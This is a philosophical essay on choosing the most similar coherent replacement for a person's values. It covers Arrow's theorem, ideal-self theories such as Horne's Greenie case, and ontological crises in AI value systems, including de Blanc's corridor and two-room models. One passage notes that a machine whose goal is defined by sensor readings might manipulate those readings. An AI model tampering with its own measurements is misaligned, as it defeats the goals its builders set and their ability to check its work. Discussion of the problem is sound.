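In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining voters' rankings into a collective ranking meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Morreau puts respects of similarity in place of voters. Kroedel and Huber (2013), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow*, had the same idea independently. Applied to replacements, the conditions are:

- Ordering: overall similarity ranks all the replacements, possibly with ties, and is transitive.
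- Dominance: a replacement that is more similar than another in every respect is more similar overall.
- Independence: the overall comparison of two replacements depends only on which of them is more similar in each respect.
- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives an answer however the respects rank the replacements.
- No dictator: no single respect always decides the overall comparison regardless of the others.

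If there are at least three replacements, no rule meets all five. To see why, suppose that a rule meets the first four.

1. Take a case in which R is the least similar replacement in every respect. By dominance, R is last overall. Now move R to the top in one respect after another. At the end, R is first overall.
2. R is never in between. Suppose P were at least as similar overall as R, and R at least as similar as Q. R is at the top or the bottom in every respect, so we could put Q ahead of P in all of them without changing how either compares with R. By independence and transitivity, P would still be at least as similar overall as Q, which dominance forbids.
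3. So R jumps from last to first when it moves up in one particular respect. Call this respect d.
4. Take any case in which P is ahead of Q in d. Place R between them in d, at the top in the respects where it moved up before d, and at the bottom in the rest. R now compares with P as it did just before the jump, so P is ahead of R overall. R compares with Q as it did just after the jump, so R is ahead of Q. By transitivity P is ahead of Q, and by independence this does not depend on where we placed R.

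Respect d therefore determines how P and Q rank overall, regardless of the other respects. A further short step extends this to every pair, which makes d a dictator.

### Which condition to give up

The adviser could accept a dictator by ranking the respects in order of importance and using each only to break ties left by the more important ones. If commitments come first, she chooses Q. But she would then have to rank Q below a replacement that keeps all ten commitments but only 25 of the 100 rankings and 5% of his choices. Lewis warned that trying too hard for similarity in one respect produces excessive differences in others.

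Lewis nevertheless proposed what looks like an order of priority in 1979. Critics had pointed out that "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" seems true, even though a world where a small fault stops the missiles is surely more like ours than one where everybody dies. Lewis replied that avoiding widespread violations of natural law matters most, then maximising the region that matches our world exactly, then avoiding small violations, while approximate similarity matters little or not at all. He chose these priorities so that the right counterfactuals would come out true, which requires us to have firm opinions about many counterfactuals already. An adviser has no similar set of judgments about which replacement is really the man's own, since similarity was supposed to supply them.

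If the adviser gives up independence, she can award points for position. With three replacements, she could give two points for first place in a respect and one for second. P, Q and R then get three points each. Now suppose somebody proposes S, which keeps 88 rankings, four commitments and 68% of his choices. Nobody would adopt S, because it is worse than P in every respect. But with four replacements, first place is worth three points, and P gets 6, R 5, Q 4 and S 3. P wins only because somebody proposed S, which is a poor reason to give him one set of values rather than another.

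The unrestricted domain is also open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* entry reports Susan Hurley's argument that a rule for weighing moral criteria need not handle every possible ranking. A voter can change her mind about the candidates, but a moral criterion can rank given alternatives in only one way. The same applies to the man's three replacements, because arithmetic determines how similar each one is to his original values. Some combinations are impossible, because a replacement that keeps all 100 rankings must keep all ten commitments.

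But a general similarity criterion must also work for other people and other replacements, which will involve different combinations. Kroedel and Huber add that Arrow's problem returns if there is even one collection of respects that vary independently. A restriction helps only if it excludes the troublesome cases, and the table above shows one of them.

Finally, the adviser could stop requiring a complete ranking and compare two replacements only when one is at least as similar to the original values as the other in every respect. This eliminates S and leaves P, Q and R unranked against each other. Morreau thinks such gaps make overall similarity useless for metaphysics. For example, someone exactly like you except for having grown up in a travelling circus would not count as more like you than a stranger whose childhood was more like yours. The gaps seem more tolerable for values, because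 ruling out some replacements is already useful, although the adviser is still left with three.

### Measuring the respects on a common scale

Arrow's conditions use only the order of the replacements in each respect, but the table contains more information. Kroedel and Huber propose giving each respect a number and taking a weighted sum. In their example, a department hires Alice and would have turned to Brenda or Charlotte if Alice had declined. Charlotte has one book and no articles, and Brenda has articles but no book. Brenda is the department's second choice if she has 40 articles, but Charlotte is if Brenda has only two. Any rule that counts a book as worth between 3 and 39 articles gets both cases right.

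Numerical degrees of similarity are not enough to avoid the impossibility, as Morreau shows for respects whose unit and zero point are arbitrary. By changing these, we can turn the two numbers for any pair of replacements into any other two numbers in the same order, so we learn no more about that pair from the numbers than from their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the economist Amartya Sen with the corresponding result for voters, that strengths of preference avoid the impossibility only if we can compare them between people.

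The adviser is better placed, because the shares in her table have a natural zero and a natural maximum. She can turn all three into percentages and add them with whatever weights she likes:

| Weights for rankings, commitments and choices | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 210 | 230 | 220 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 280 | 290 | 300 |
| 4, 1, 1 | 480 | 470 | 430 |

Each replacement ranks as most similar under some weights. Multiplying the percentages instead of adding them would avoid the need for a common unit and would also rank Q first, but squaring the share of choices kept before multiplying would rank R first. The common scale avoids Arrow's impossibility result by allowing the adviser a consistent rule with no dictator, but it doesn't determine which such rule she should use.

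Morreau doubts that there are right weights for the different respects of similarity. If someone who resembles you gets a little heavier, he asks, how much closer to yours must their temperature become to restore the original resemblance? Kroedel and Huber reply that the question is only vague. If Jones is heavier and much hotter than you and gains a kilogram, he would have to cool only a little to make up for it, but if he gains a hundred kilograms, he would have to cool a great deal.

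They seem right about values as well. Most people would agree that preserving a man's promise to his children matters more than preserving his ranking of two brands of coffee, so we can give values at least rough weights. Rough weights are enough when every reasonable weighting gives the same answer, as with the book and the articles. They are not enough for P, Q and R if it is reasonable either to weight everything equally or to give behaviour double weight. In that case it is indeterminate which of Q and R is nearer, even if we call the problem vagueness rather than incommensurability.

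### Letting context set the weights

Lewis welcomed the vagueness because he thought the context of a conversation resolves it. One person may say that if Caesar had commanded in the Korean War, he would have used the atom bomb, and another may say that he would have used catapults. Lewis held that either statement can be true, depending on whether listeners give more weight to modern knowledge of weapons or to Caesar's own knowledge.

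The philosopher Nelson Goodman drew a more sceptical conclusion from such shifts. In *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020), a French translation of an older essay, he describes luggage at an airport check-in. A passer-by may notice the bags' shape and color, while the pilot cares mostly about their weight and the owners about their destination. Which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them and why.

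Goodman also shows that we cannot avoid the question by counting every shared property. If each group of things counts as a property that its members share, then any two objects in a world of three share exactly two properties: belonging to the group of those two and belonging to the group of all three. In a world of n objects, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² properties. By this count, every pair is equally similar until someone decides which properties are important. Goodman argues that once someone names the relevant property, the word "similar" adds nothing, because saying that two things are similar in being red only means that both are red.

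The same holds for replacements. If the adviser defines "as similar as possible" as keeping the most rankings, she could drop the word "similar" and just recommend keeping the most rankings. If the man then asked why he should want that, she could not answer that it keeps him most like himself, because by her definition that only means it keeps the most rankings.

Context may still settle the weights when a replacement has a narrow purpose. A shop that wants to predict a man's purchases should give most weight to his behaviour, and a doctor following his wishes while he is unconscious should probably give most weight to his strongest commitments. A replacement meant to guide all his decisions has no narrow purpose to fix the weights. Morreau allows that people may sometimes invent them. For example, car enthusiasts can decide how many original parts a rebuilt car needs to count as the one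 James Dean crashed. But Morreau denies that anyone could settle in this way whether some future person is you. Values seem to fall between these two cases. A man has some authority to decide which parts of his outlook matter most, so if he chooses the weights himself, the adviser has a good reason to use them. But this would be a new choice, and his preferences among weights could be as inconsistent as the preferences he started with.

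### Whether there is one closest candidate

Even with fixed weights, there may be no single closest replacement. Philosophers have debated a similar question about possible worlds. Robert Stalnaker's theory of counterfactuals assumes that one world is always the closest, while Lewis allowed ties. The standard test case, from W. V. Quine, supposes that the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian, had been compatriots. A world where both are Italian seems no closer to ours than one where both are French.

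Lewis requires the conclusion to hold in every closest world. His *Ordering Semantics* describes this condition as common ground among the rival theories when there are finitely many worlds. If the two worlds tie, it is false that Bizet would have been Italian and false that Verdi would have been French, but true that one or the other would have happened. Stalnaker's defenders can say that one world is closest but that it is indeterminate which, so neither the claim about Bizet nor the claim about Verdi is determinately true or false. On either view, the adviser can rely on whatever all the closest candidates have in common, but must find another basis for deciding the rest.

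Lewis also argued that there may be no closest world. Suppose a line under an inch long had been longer than an inch. Whatever length we choose for it, a slightly shorter one would still be over an inch and closer to the truth. Repairs of the Allais choices can fail in the same way. Suppose a friend insists on keeping the woman's preference for the certain million, gamble A, over gamble B. Her utility for $1 million must then be above 10/11, which reverses her preference for D over C. The friend wants C to beat D by as little as possible, so the utility should be as close to 10/11 as possible. But at exactly 10/11 her preference for A disappears, and for any higher value there is another that is closer, as 0.9091 is closer than 0.91. So there is no nearest replacement.

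## Which ideal self is most like you

The adviser's three replacements rearranged a man's values without adding to his knowledge. Many philosophers think a good replacement should also correct a person's ignorance. In Bernard Williams's standard example, a man wants to drink what is in his glass because he believes it is gin, but it is petrol. He seems to have no reason to drink it, since he would stop wanting to if he knew what it was.

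Williams and others therefore look to an ideal self, a hypothetical version of a person that is fully informed and coherent. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", his name for confronting desires with the relevant information. Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that something is good for a person if her fully informed self, thinking about her actual situation, would want her to want it. The informed self might know a city by heart and still want the actual person to want a map. Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) concerns reasons for action. Hubin explains in *Converging on values* (1999) that Smith separates motivating reasons, which depend on a person's actual desires, from normative reasons, which depend on what her fully rational self would want her to do. This rational self has no relevant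 false beliefs, does not suffer from depression or apathy, and wants her desires to form a coherent and justified whole.

Full information can add to a person's good as well as subtract from it. Someone who has never heard of kiwi fruit has no desire to eat one, but if she would love the taste, most of these theories imply that she has some reason to try it.

### Why defer to an ideal self

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked what justifies ideal-self theories in improving a person's desires before using them to determine what is good for her. Charging a watch's battery before checking the time makes sense, he argued, because the correct time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and a fresh battery would improve nothing. Ideal-self theories hold that a person's desires make things good for her, rather than track what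 is already good for her. Enoch thought that wanting plausible answers was not enough to justify idealising, and concluded that defenders of these theories have no principled reason to do it unless they openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value.

Sobel (2009) replies in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that a desire formed in ignorance is a desire for the option as the person falsely imagines it. Careful testers of ice cream flavours might have people cleanse their palates between samples and vary the order, so that people respond to the flavour and not to lingering toothpaste. The testers need no prior view about which flavour anyone ought to like. Similarly, information lets a person respond to a job or a marriage as it would really be.

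This is a good defence of requiring information, but not of requiring coherence. The woman with circular preferences over three flats may already have an accurate picture of all three. Learning more might not remove the cycle, and Sobel's argument gives her no way to choose which preference to give up. An ideal-self theory needs another rule for that choice, and the similarity criterion is a natural candidate.

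### Greenie

In *Too many cooks* (Synthese, 2022), Alex Horne argues that a person usually has many ideal selves. His example is Greenie, who wants health, happiness, intellectual stimulation, rich experiences and meaningful relationships, and has a very strong desire to protect the environment. With full information and consistent values, she could be a marine biologist in Port-aux-Français, a climate scientist in New York, a green-technology investor in Brussels or an eco-terrorist. Horne supposes that as an eco-terrorist she would enjoy planning attacks on coal-fired power stations, make close friends among her accomplices and feel an overwhelming sense of purpose. She has never thought of living this way, but it could still suit her, just as someone who has never thought of kiwi fruit could love it.

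Someone who believes in objective values can rule out the eco-terrorist because killing people is wrong whatever Greenie wants. An ideal-self theory is based only on her own desires, so Horne thinks it rules out fewer possibilities.

Horne finds even more ideal selves if they may give up some of Greenie's values. The investor might damage her health but gain so much experience, and do so much for the environment, that the trade-off seems reasonable by Greenie's own standards. According to Horne, Greenie has as many ideal selves as there are consistent sets of values to start from, and a set can contain a single value. If she had ten values and none conflicted, there would be 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 starting sets.

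### Whether informed selves would agree

Greenie would not have to choose among her ideal selves if full information led them all to want the same thing. Smith went further in *The Moral Problem*, claiming that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in given circumstances, and that if they would not, nobody has any normative reasons. He counted tastes as part of the circumstances, so a beer drinker and a wine drinker can agree that whoever prefers wine has a reason to go to the wine bar.

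Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, objects that people do not treat all their preferences as tastes. He borrows an example from Allan Gibbard, who disliked spinach but was willing to eat it if he came to like it, whereas he wanted not to be cruel even if he came to want cruelty. For their desires to converge fully, rational people would have to agree on which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and also share the ideals. Some of these ideals are about what kind of person to be, and people often hold them without thinking that reason requires them. Sobel also finds it absurd that a person would have no reason to avoid pain merely because other rational people ended up with different desires.

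Smith's main evidence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement. Sobel answers that much past agreement rested on factual errors, religious authority and a shared upbringing, or arose because dissenters were badly placed to object. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith writes that his book's account of how reason can criticise intrinsic desires (desires for things for their own sake) was wrong, and he looks for a better one in the nature of agency.

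Greenie's case requires less agreement than Smith claimed, because only her own ideal selves have to converge. These selves share an upbringing and a moral vocabulary, which Sobel lists among the things that make agreement easier, so his historical objection has less force here. His point about personal ideals still applies, because the biologist and the eco-terrorist disagree about what kind of person Greenie should be, and neither has to be wrong about any fact.

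Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) gives another reason to doubt convergence. It discusses "ideally coherent eccentrics", whose values are strange although their information and reasoning are faultless. The title refers to Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. If he is already informed and coherent, the ideal self most like him is himself, still indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays.

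Which ideal self is most like the man depends on the date as well as the distance measure. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes a version of the case in which his preferences change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he regrets having scheduled an agonising operation for that day. The man on Monday and the man on Tuesday then want opposite things, and each has his own nearest ideal self.

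### Whether one self could know enough

Another hope is that a single ideal self could survey all of Greenie's possible lives and rank them. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls this a "birds-eye point of view", which would include every point of view a person would have while leading those lives. She doubts that anyone could occupy it.

Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, illustrates the difficulty by contrasting a choice of ice cream with a choice of how to live. Choosing liquorice over peach leaves a person's tastes as they were, but someone who decides whether to be considerate or insensitive towards other people all her life is also deciding which of her sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. To appreciate either life fully, she must already be a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so much between them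 that she would have no independent personality with which to prefer one. In a smaller example from Sobel, an adviser who must know what every possible first kiss would be like cannot experience the second of them as someone who has never kissed anybody.

Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but not that she is impossible. He adds that the argument affects only theories that require complete information. A theory based on what Greenie would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing could survive it.

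But even limited information can conflict with similarity. Rosati considers someone who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how much this hurts them, her adviser needs empathy, which the person herself may lack. The adviser then cares about things the person doesn't, and the person may be unmoved by the advice. So learning the facts might change Greenie's values, and make her a different sort of person, before we start making those values consistent.

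### The case for the nearest ideal self

Horne considers using similarity to break the tie between ideal selves. Greenie would follow whichever coherent, informed self was most like her. Some philosophers of science similarly recommend choosing, among equally coherent theories, the one that requires the smallest change in our existing beliefs.

Horne objects to this with a dilemma about where the demand for similarity comes from. If similarity is a value independent of Greenie's desires, an ideal-self theory can't use it, because such a theory bases what is good for her on those desires alone. If similarity is part of what idealising someone means, every ideal self already satisfies it, so it can't be used to rank one above another.

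The part about meaning works well against requirements that a candidate either meets or fails, such as consistency. It works less well against a requirement to be nearest to Greenie, because if one candidate is nearest, only that candidate meets the requirement and the others aren't ideal selves at all. Horne allows for this by adding that a defender must show that similarity produces a single self and that this self should outrank those formed with more weight on elegance or creativity. The argument then depends on whether a defender can show both.

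We have a strong reason to give similarity some role. Suppose Greenie is fully informed and her ten values don't conflict. A sensible theory would return the values she already has. But if every consistent set of her values is an acceptable starting point, she may have as many as 1,023 ideal selves, and all but one of them start by abandoning something she cares about for no reason. The gym-goer's dolphin-riding utility function had the same fault. Idealisation therefore needs at least a rule that a person loses a value only if new information undermines it or a conflict forces it out.

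This rule is weaker than the similarity criterion. Suppose Greenie learns that only violent sabotage would protect the environment as much as she wants. It would also put her in danger and keep her away from her elderly parents. She can keep her environmental commitment in full, or she can compromise on it and keep three other values. Each choice gives up only what the conflict forces out, so the rule permits both. To say which is nearer, we have to count the values somehow, and Horne asks whether we should do so by number, entailments, strength or duration. Some invented figures for Greenie show how much this matters:

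| Value | Strength | Years held | Other preferences that follow from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the environment at any cost | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Avoiding violence | 3 | 25 | 5 |
| Caring for her parents | 3 | 20 | 3 |
| Staying healthy | 2 | 15 | 2 |

The peaceful self keeps three of your four values, and those three have been held for 60 years, compared with three years for the environment. But the eco-terrorist is closer to you by strength (9 to 8) and by entailments (12 to 10). The count of values also depends on how we write the list. If we replace "the environment" with forests, rivers, oceans and the climate, the eco-terrorist keeps four values and the peaceful self keeps three.

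Horne thinks that many people will have several equally conservative ideal selves, but he doesn't prove it. Exact ties may be uncommon when strengths and durations can take many values. His question about how to count is harder to answer, because the measures can give different results even when none of them produces a tie. Arrow's theorem rules out any acceptable way of combining them by rank alone, so somebody would have to choose weights.

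### Whether a nearer self has more authority

Even if somebody found the right measure and it selected the marine biologist, Horne would still ask why Greenie should listen to her and not to the eco-terrorist.

Perhaps the ideal self most like you is the one that keeps the most values and so has the richest outlook, while other ideal selves may devote themselves to a single cause. Horne replies that an ideal self who starts with few values can acquire many more, because people form new desires when they try to make their existing ones fit together and justify each other. He also points out that a preference for richness would need its own defence. Both replies seem right, but richness is also poor evidence of similarity, since a stranger's values may be rich without giving the friend at the gym any reason to shop by them.

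A better answer is that the nearest ideal self keeps more of what the actual Greenie cares about. Horne objects that this treats some ideal selves as more her than others, when each is Greenie with full information and faultless reasoning. He also denies that her present outlook has any special authority, because on these theories it is only a set of psychological facts about someone who makes mistakes, which idealising is meant to correct.

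However, two selves can both be Greenie without representing her equally well. A doctor might find two sets of instructions from a fifty-year-old patient, one written when she was thirty and the other last year. The same person wrote both, but the recent set is a better guide, largely because it is more likely to match what she values now.

Loeb (1995) suggests why values matter more than beliefs here. He notes that people identify with what motivates them in a way they don't identify with what they know. Perfectly informed people would all know the same things, but we can still imagine them wanting different things. Loeb uses this to explain the appeal of full-information theories, which he considers untenable, but it also supports choosing the ideal self whose values are most similar to one's own. Greenie can lose all her false beliefs and keep what makes her outlook her own, but each value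 she gives up leaves less of that outlook for an ideal self to represent.

Preferring the most similar ideal self need not preserve her mistakes. The man with the petrol was wrong about what was in his glass, so we need not preserve his desire to drink it. We can make the changes that the facts require and use similarity only to choose among other changes. Greenie's biologist and eco-terrorist selves know the same facts, so preferring the one more like her preserves no error. If her present values had no authority at all, it would be hard to explain why we should idealise her values and not somebody else's.

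So large differences in similarity should count. An ideal self who keeps nearly everything Greenie cares about represents her better than one who keeps almost nothing. But using similarity to pick a single winner would give an ideal self who keeps 90 of her rankings complete authority over one who keeps 89, and such a small difference hardly justifies that. The best defence of conservatism supports ruling out very dissimilar selves more than it supports obeying the most similar one.

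### A vote among ideal selves

Horne offers two solutions of his own. In the one he calls democratic, the ideal selves vote on what the actual person should do. Suppose Greenie has seven of them, with the following rankings:

- Three prefer sabotage, then biology, then climate science.
- Two prefer biology, then climate science, then sabotage.
- Two prefer climate science, then biology, then sabotage.

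If only first choices count, sabotage wins with three of the seven votes, although the other four voters rank it last and it would lose a two-way vote against either alternative. Horne next considers the Borda count, which awards points for position and which the adviser could apply to her three replacements. Biology then wins with 9 points, while sabotage and climate science get 6 each. Horne expects extreme options to cancel out in roughly this way, leaving something moderate.

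He recognises that voting rules can produce ties, but is fairly confident that some rule could solve the technical problems. He is more troubled that the result would mean little to Greenie. She couldn't do the calculation, and if somebody told her the outcome, she might reasonably be unmoved, since the selves who supported biology could have done so for contradictory reasons. Ideal-self theories were attractive because they connected a person's reasons with what moves her.

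The result also depends on which ideal selves get separate votes. The three saboteurs may differ only in which power stations they would attack, so we could count them as one self. Or we could draw finer distinctions and count them as seven, in which case sabotage would win the Borda count by 14 points to 13. To decide how different two ideal selves must be to get separate votes, we need a measure of similarity, which the vote was supposed to make unnecessary.

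### Choosing a trustee

Horne prefers his other solution, which he models on trusteeship. If Greenie were aware of all her ideal selves, she would choose to be one of them, and she should do what that one would want her to do. She would choose as she is now, with her limited knowledge, by how much each self appeals to her. The chosen self then acts like a trustee, with full discretion over her goals, even where her present preferences differ.

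Horne argues that Greenie can choose among the remaining candidates because idealisation has already made every one of them informed and coherent. This answers the objection that it is odd to give her the final say when her ignorance and inconsistency were the reason for consulting ideal selves.

That is a sensible reply, but a defender of similarity can use it too. If Greenie may use her present outlook to choose among equally ideal selves, Horne can't dismiss similarity on the ground that this outlook has no special authority. His proposal does have the advantage of relying on Greenie's response to her ideal selves rather than on somebody else's measurement of them. Horne imagines her contemplating the eco-terrorist and realising with a rush that this is what she has been looking for all along, which we couldn't learn by counting the values she keeps.

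Horne also considers whether she is making a mistake if she chooses the biologist but soon starts living as the investor would want. He argues that she can be, even though both were ideal selves, because her choice changes which ideal selves she has. Any later ideal self must take account of her commitment to the biologist and the downsides of abandoning it. She may switch if some version of the investor is still one of her ideal selves, but she can't go back to following the version she turned down.

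The solution requires a fact about which self she would choose. Horne accepts this, and says that the original problem would remain if that choice were also indeterminate, which it may well be. Horne grants that nobody could be aware of all her ideal selves, so the choice takes place in impossible circumstances, and several answers might be equally defensible. If somebody instead described the selves to Greenie one at a time, the descriptions could influence her, as written arguments influenced people who reconsidered Allais's gambles. Her preferences among the selves could also run in a circle, like those of the woman with three flats. She might prefer the biologist to the investor for her integrity, the investor to the climate scientist for her influence, and the climate scientist to the biologist because she lives nearer her parents.

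Horne notes that people reason somewhat like this in everyday life, for example when they choose a role model or turn down a powerful job because they don't want to become the person it would require. But these are real choices, and unlike hypothetical ones, they can settle a question that had no answer beforehand.

### Carlsmith on the choice of procedure

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith raises the problem at an earlier stage, by asking which procedure for idealising someone is right. One of his examples is Francene, who prefers a holiday in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. He supposes that on reflection she would rank New York first, San Francisco second and Los Angeles third. Her original preferences form the same kind of cycle as the flat-hunter's, so two other rankings are equally close to them. Reflection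 might single out one of the three, but only if she would reach the same ranking however she reflected.

One way to choose a procedure is to ignore her opinions about procedures and give her full information. Carlsmith worries that nobody like her could hold it. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light that compute something Carlsmith can't understand. He can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or gone badly wrong. Different routes to full information may also lead to different values. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist may regard it as brainwashing before she reads it, but would regard it as an insight afterward. Similarity doesn't help here, because it only measures how much she would change, not whether the change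 was an improvement.

Another way is to use whichever procedure she now favours. But she may be torn between procedures, just as she is between cities. It is also unclear why her views about how to reflect should override everything else she values. If she learned that her preferred method would make her give up something she cherishes, she might reasonably reject the method.

Asking which procedure her ideal self would favour is circular, because we need a procedure to find that self. Requiring an ideal self to approve of the process that produced it doesn't help much. A person brainwashed into maximising the number of paperclips could approve of the brainwashing because it led her to value paperclips. There is also no natural point at which to stop adding checks. If ten copies of a person think for a thousand years, a hundred copies might still find a mistake in their conclusion.

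Carlsmith grants that different procedures may agree on a lot. Few plausible versions of him would want to eat as many bricks as possible, so spending his resources on that would be a mistake, even if his ideal selves disagree about much else. Where they disagree, he thinks a person has to choose, and that the choice partly creates her values.

Carlsmith goes further here than Horne, who thinks Greenie's hypothetical choice gives one ideal self authority over her. Carlsmith thinks a person can refuse such authority even if every procedure leads to the same ideal self. When a friend was distressed that his ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith thought the friend could reject that self and work towards a different ideal.

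This avoids having to identify the one correct ideal self, but it weakens the sense in which a person can be wrong about her values. Ideal selves were supposed to reveal such errors. Carlsmith can still explain the mistake of the man who drinks petrol, because he already wants gin and is wrong about how to get it. But if two of Greenie's basic values conflict and she may reject any ideal self's advice, no ideal self can show that she resolved the conflict wrongly. Nobody else can make this kind of choice for her either. A friend acting for Greenie while she is away could still avoid whatever nearly all her plausible ideal selves reject, and keep her other options open until she returns.

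## When the concepts behind a value change

Greenie's ideal selves knew far more than she did, but they could still state her values in her own terms. Sometimes new knowledge takes away the concepts a person used to state a value. Suppose a woman wants to go on living, and thinks of herself as a single thing that either continues or ends. She then reads *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which Derek Parfit describes people who divide in two, and a machine that scans a traveller, destroys her body and builds an exact copy on another planet. The woman's wish was about a further fact, whether she herself survives, but Parfit argues that there is no such fact beyond the physical and psychological links between an earlier and a later person.

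niplav, who uses this example, expects such a person to carry the wish over to the new picture and not simply give it up. She could do this in several ways. In ordinary life a person's body, memories and character continue together, so her past choices don't show how much she cares about each. If she now values the continuation of her memories and character, she should be willing to use the machine. If she values the continuation of her brain, she should refuse. Both replacements fit everything she has chosen so far. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, asks a similar question about humanity, namely who counts as "us" when people talk about our survival.

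Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this kind of problem an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of things in a model of the world, and the crisis occurs when someone adopts a new ontology in which their old goal may no longer be well defined. De Blanc was writing about machines. For example, a machine might have the goal of maintaining a temperature that its programmers defined by the movement of atoms, and then adopt a quantum model without clearly defined atoms. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives the human example of a believer who loses faith in God.

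Stuart Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for cases where a concept breaks into parts that used to go together. In *“Generalised” models*, he gives the example of someone in the 1980s who was both a Croatian communist and a Yugoslav nationalist. This person did not need to rank those loyalties until Yugoslavia broke up.

### Keeping the value or dropping it

Consistency doesn't require the woman to keep her wish. *Rescuing the utility function*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes imaginary people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could consistently stop valuing warmth or start valuing the motion. The article recommends keeping the value by default, because it seems unreasonable to care about nothing merely because the world is made of parts. The similarity criterion supports the same default.

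The criterion is less helpful when the old concept covered several things. If people had valued the "heat" of a fireplace and the "heat" of chilli peppers as one thing, they would have to decide whether both kinds still matter.

If a false theory has shaped a value, we also have to decide which version of the value to start from before looking for the most similar replacement. Suppose people once believed that warmth was a fluid called caloric, and came to value the fluid. The thing most like caloric might be electricity, but it would be odd to start valuing electricity. Arbital suggests going back to the feeling about warmth that came before the theory, and carrying that over. Similarly, if the woman wanted to survive because she believed in an immortal soul, she could look for whatever most resembles a soul, or return to the fear of death she had before she heard about souls.

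Going back could also remove values that a person now regards as central. For example, belief in equal rights for everyone may have developed partly from the religious claim that God created all souls equal. Someone who rejects that claim and discards everything that developed from it might lose their belief in equal rights. Arbital leaves open which explicit moral theories to keep.

### Matching two models of a corridor

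De Blanc considers avoiding the crisis by defining a machine's goal in terms of its sensor readings, which keep the same form whatever model the machine adopts. He rejects this because people who build machines usually care about the outside world, and a machine might manipulate its own readings. Instead, he tries to work out how the concepts in the old and new models correspond by comparing how the models behave.

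Each model has a finite number of states. It gives the probability that an action will take the machine from one state to another, and the probability of each sensor reading in each state. A map φ takes every new state to a probability distribution over old states. If U is the old utility function, the utility of a new state x is the average of U under φ(x). A second map goes from old states to new ones.

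To test a pair of maps, de Blanc starts from a new state, translates it into the old model, uses the old model to predict the result of an action, and translates the prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. He runs the same test in the other direction and checks that matched states give similar sensor readings. He measures the errors by Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in the rain forecast. The best pair of maps has the smallest total error, which is the similarity criterion applied to models instead of preferences.

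De Blanc tries the method on a machine in a corridor. The machine can move left or right, and can detect whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its model of the corridor has four squares, and its utility function gives 1 to the right end and 0 to the others. The model is then corrected to five squares. A computer search from ten random starting points found several pairs of maps that no small change would improve. The best pair matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and divided the new middle square almost equally between the two old middle squares. The right end therefore keeps a utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, which is what most people would expect.

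The answer is less obvious for other goals. If the machine had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the same map would give that square a utility of 1 and the new middle square about 0.5.

### Two rooms that look alike

The machine's actions and sensors distinguish left from right, which rules out the corridor's mirror image as a rival answer. Without such a distinction, two opposite maps can fit equally well.

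Suppose a robot lives in two identical rooms joined by a door. It can stay where it is or go through the door, and its sensors show the same thing in both rooms. In its old model, the rooms are labeled X and Y, and its utility is 1 in X and 0 in Y. The robot then gets a better model of the building, in which the rooms are labeled P and Q.

| | P corresponds to | Q corresponds to | Utility of P | Utility of Q |
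|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight map | X | Y | 1 | 0 |
| Crossed map | Y | X | 0 | 1 |

If a robot starts in P and goes through the door, the new model predicts Q, and both maps give the same result. The straight map translates P into X, the old model predicts Y, and Y translates back into Q. The crossed map translates P into Y, the old model predicts X, and X also translates back into Q. Both maps also match the new model on staying, starting in Q and the sensors, so each has a total error of zero, yet they would send the robot to opposite rooms.

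De Blanc requires a map to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of their states. He also requires the map to match states one to one when two models have identical structures. In the two rooms, no single map can meet both requirements, for the same reason that no even-handed rule could choose among the three flats. A map that ignores the names must translate each new room into an even chance of X and Y. The robot would then be indifferent between the rooms, and the map would predict every action badly, with a total error of about 5.5.

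More information can break the tie. niplav's version of the method also compares where the two models place the robot at the start. If the robot certainly started in X under the old model and in P under the new one, the crossed map is wrong. If its starting room was unknown, the tie remains. Parfit's case of a person who divides in two has a similar symmetry. Both resulting people may have equally good links to the original, so those links don't determine which of them, if either, she should regard as herself.

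### From land animals to mammals

De Blanc's method attaches utilities to states. niplav points out that this excludes some reasonable preferences. If two histories visit the same states equally often but in a different order, they have the same total utility, so a machine cannot prefer to reach one of the states sooner. niplav therefore starts from strengths of preference between options, which can be whole histories. niplav also assumes that we already know how the old concepts divide into new ones.

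In niplav's example, someone prefers land animals to air animals by 1, and air animals to water animals by 2. They then learn a better classification:

- Land animals are half mammals and half insects.
- Air animals are 45% birds, 45% insects and 10% mammals.
- Water animals are 90% fish and 10% mammals.

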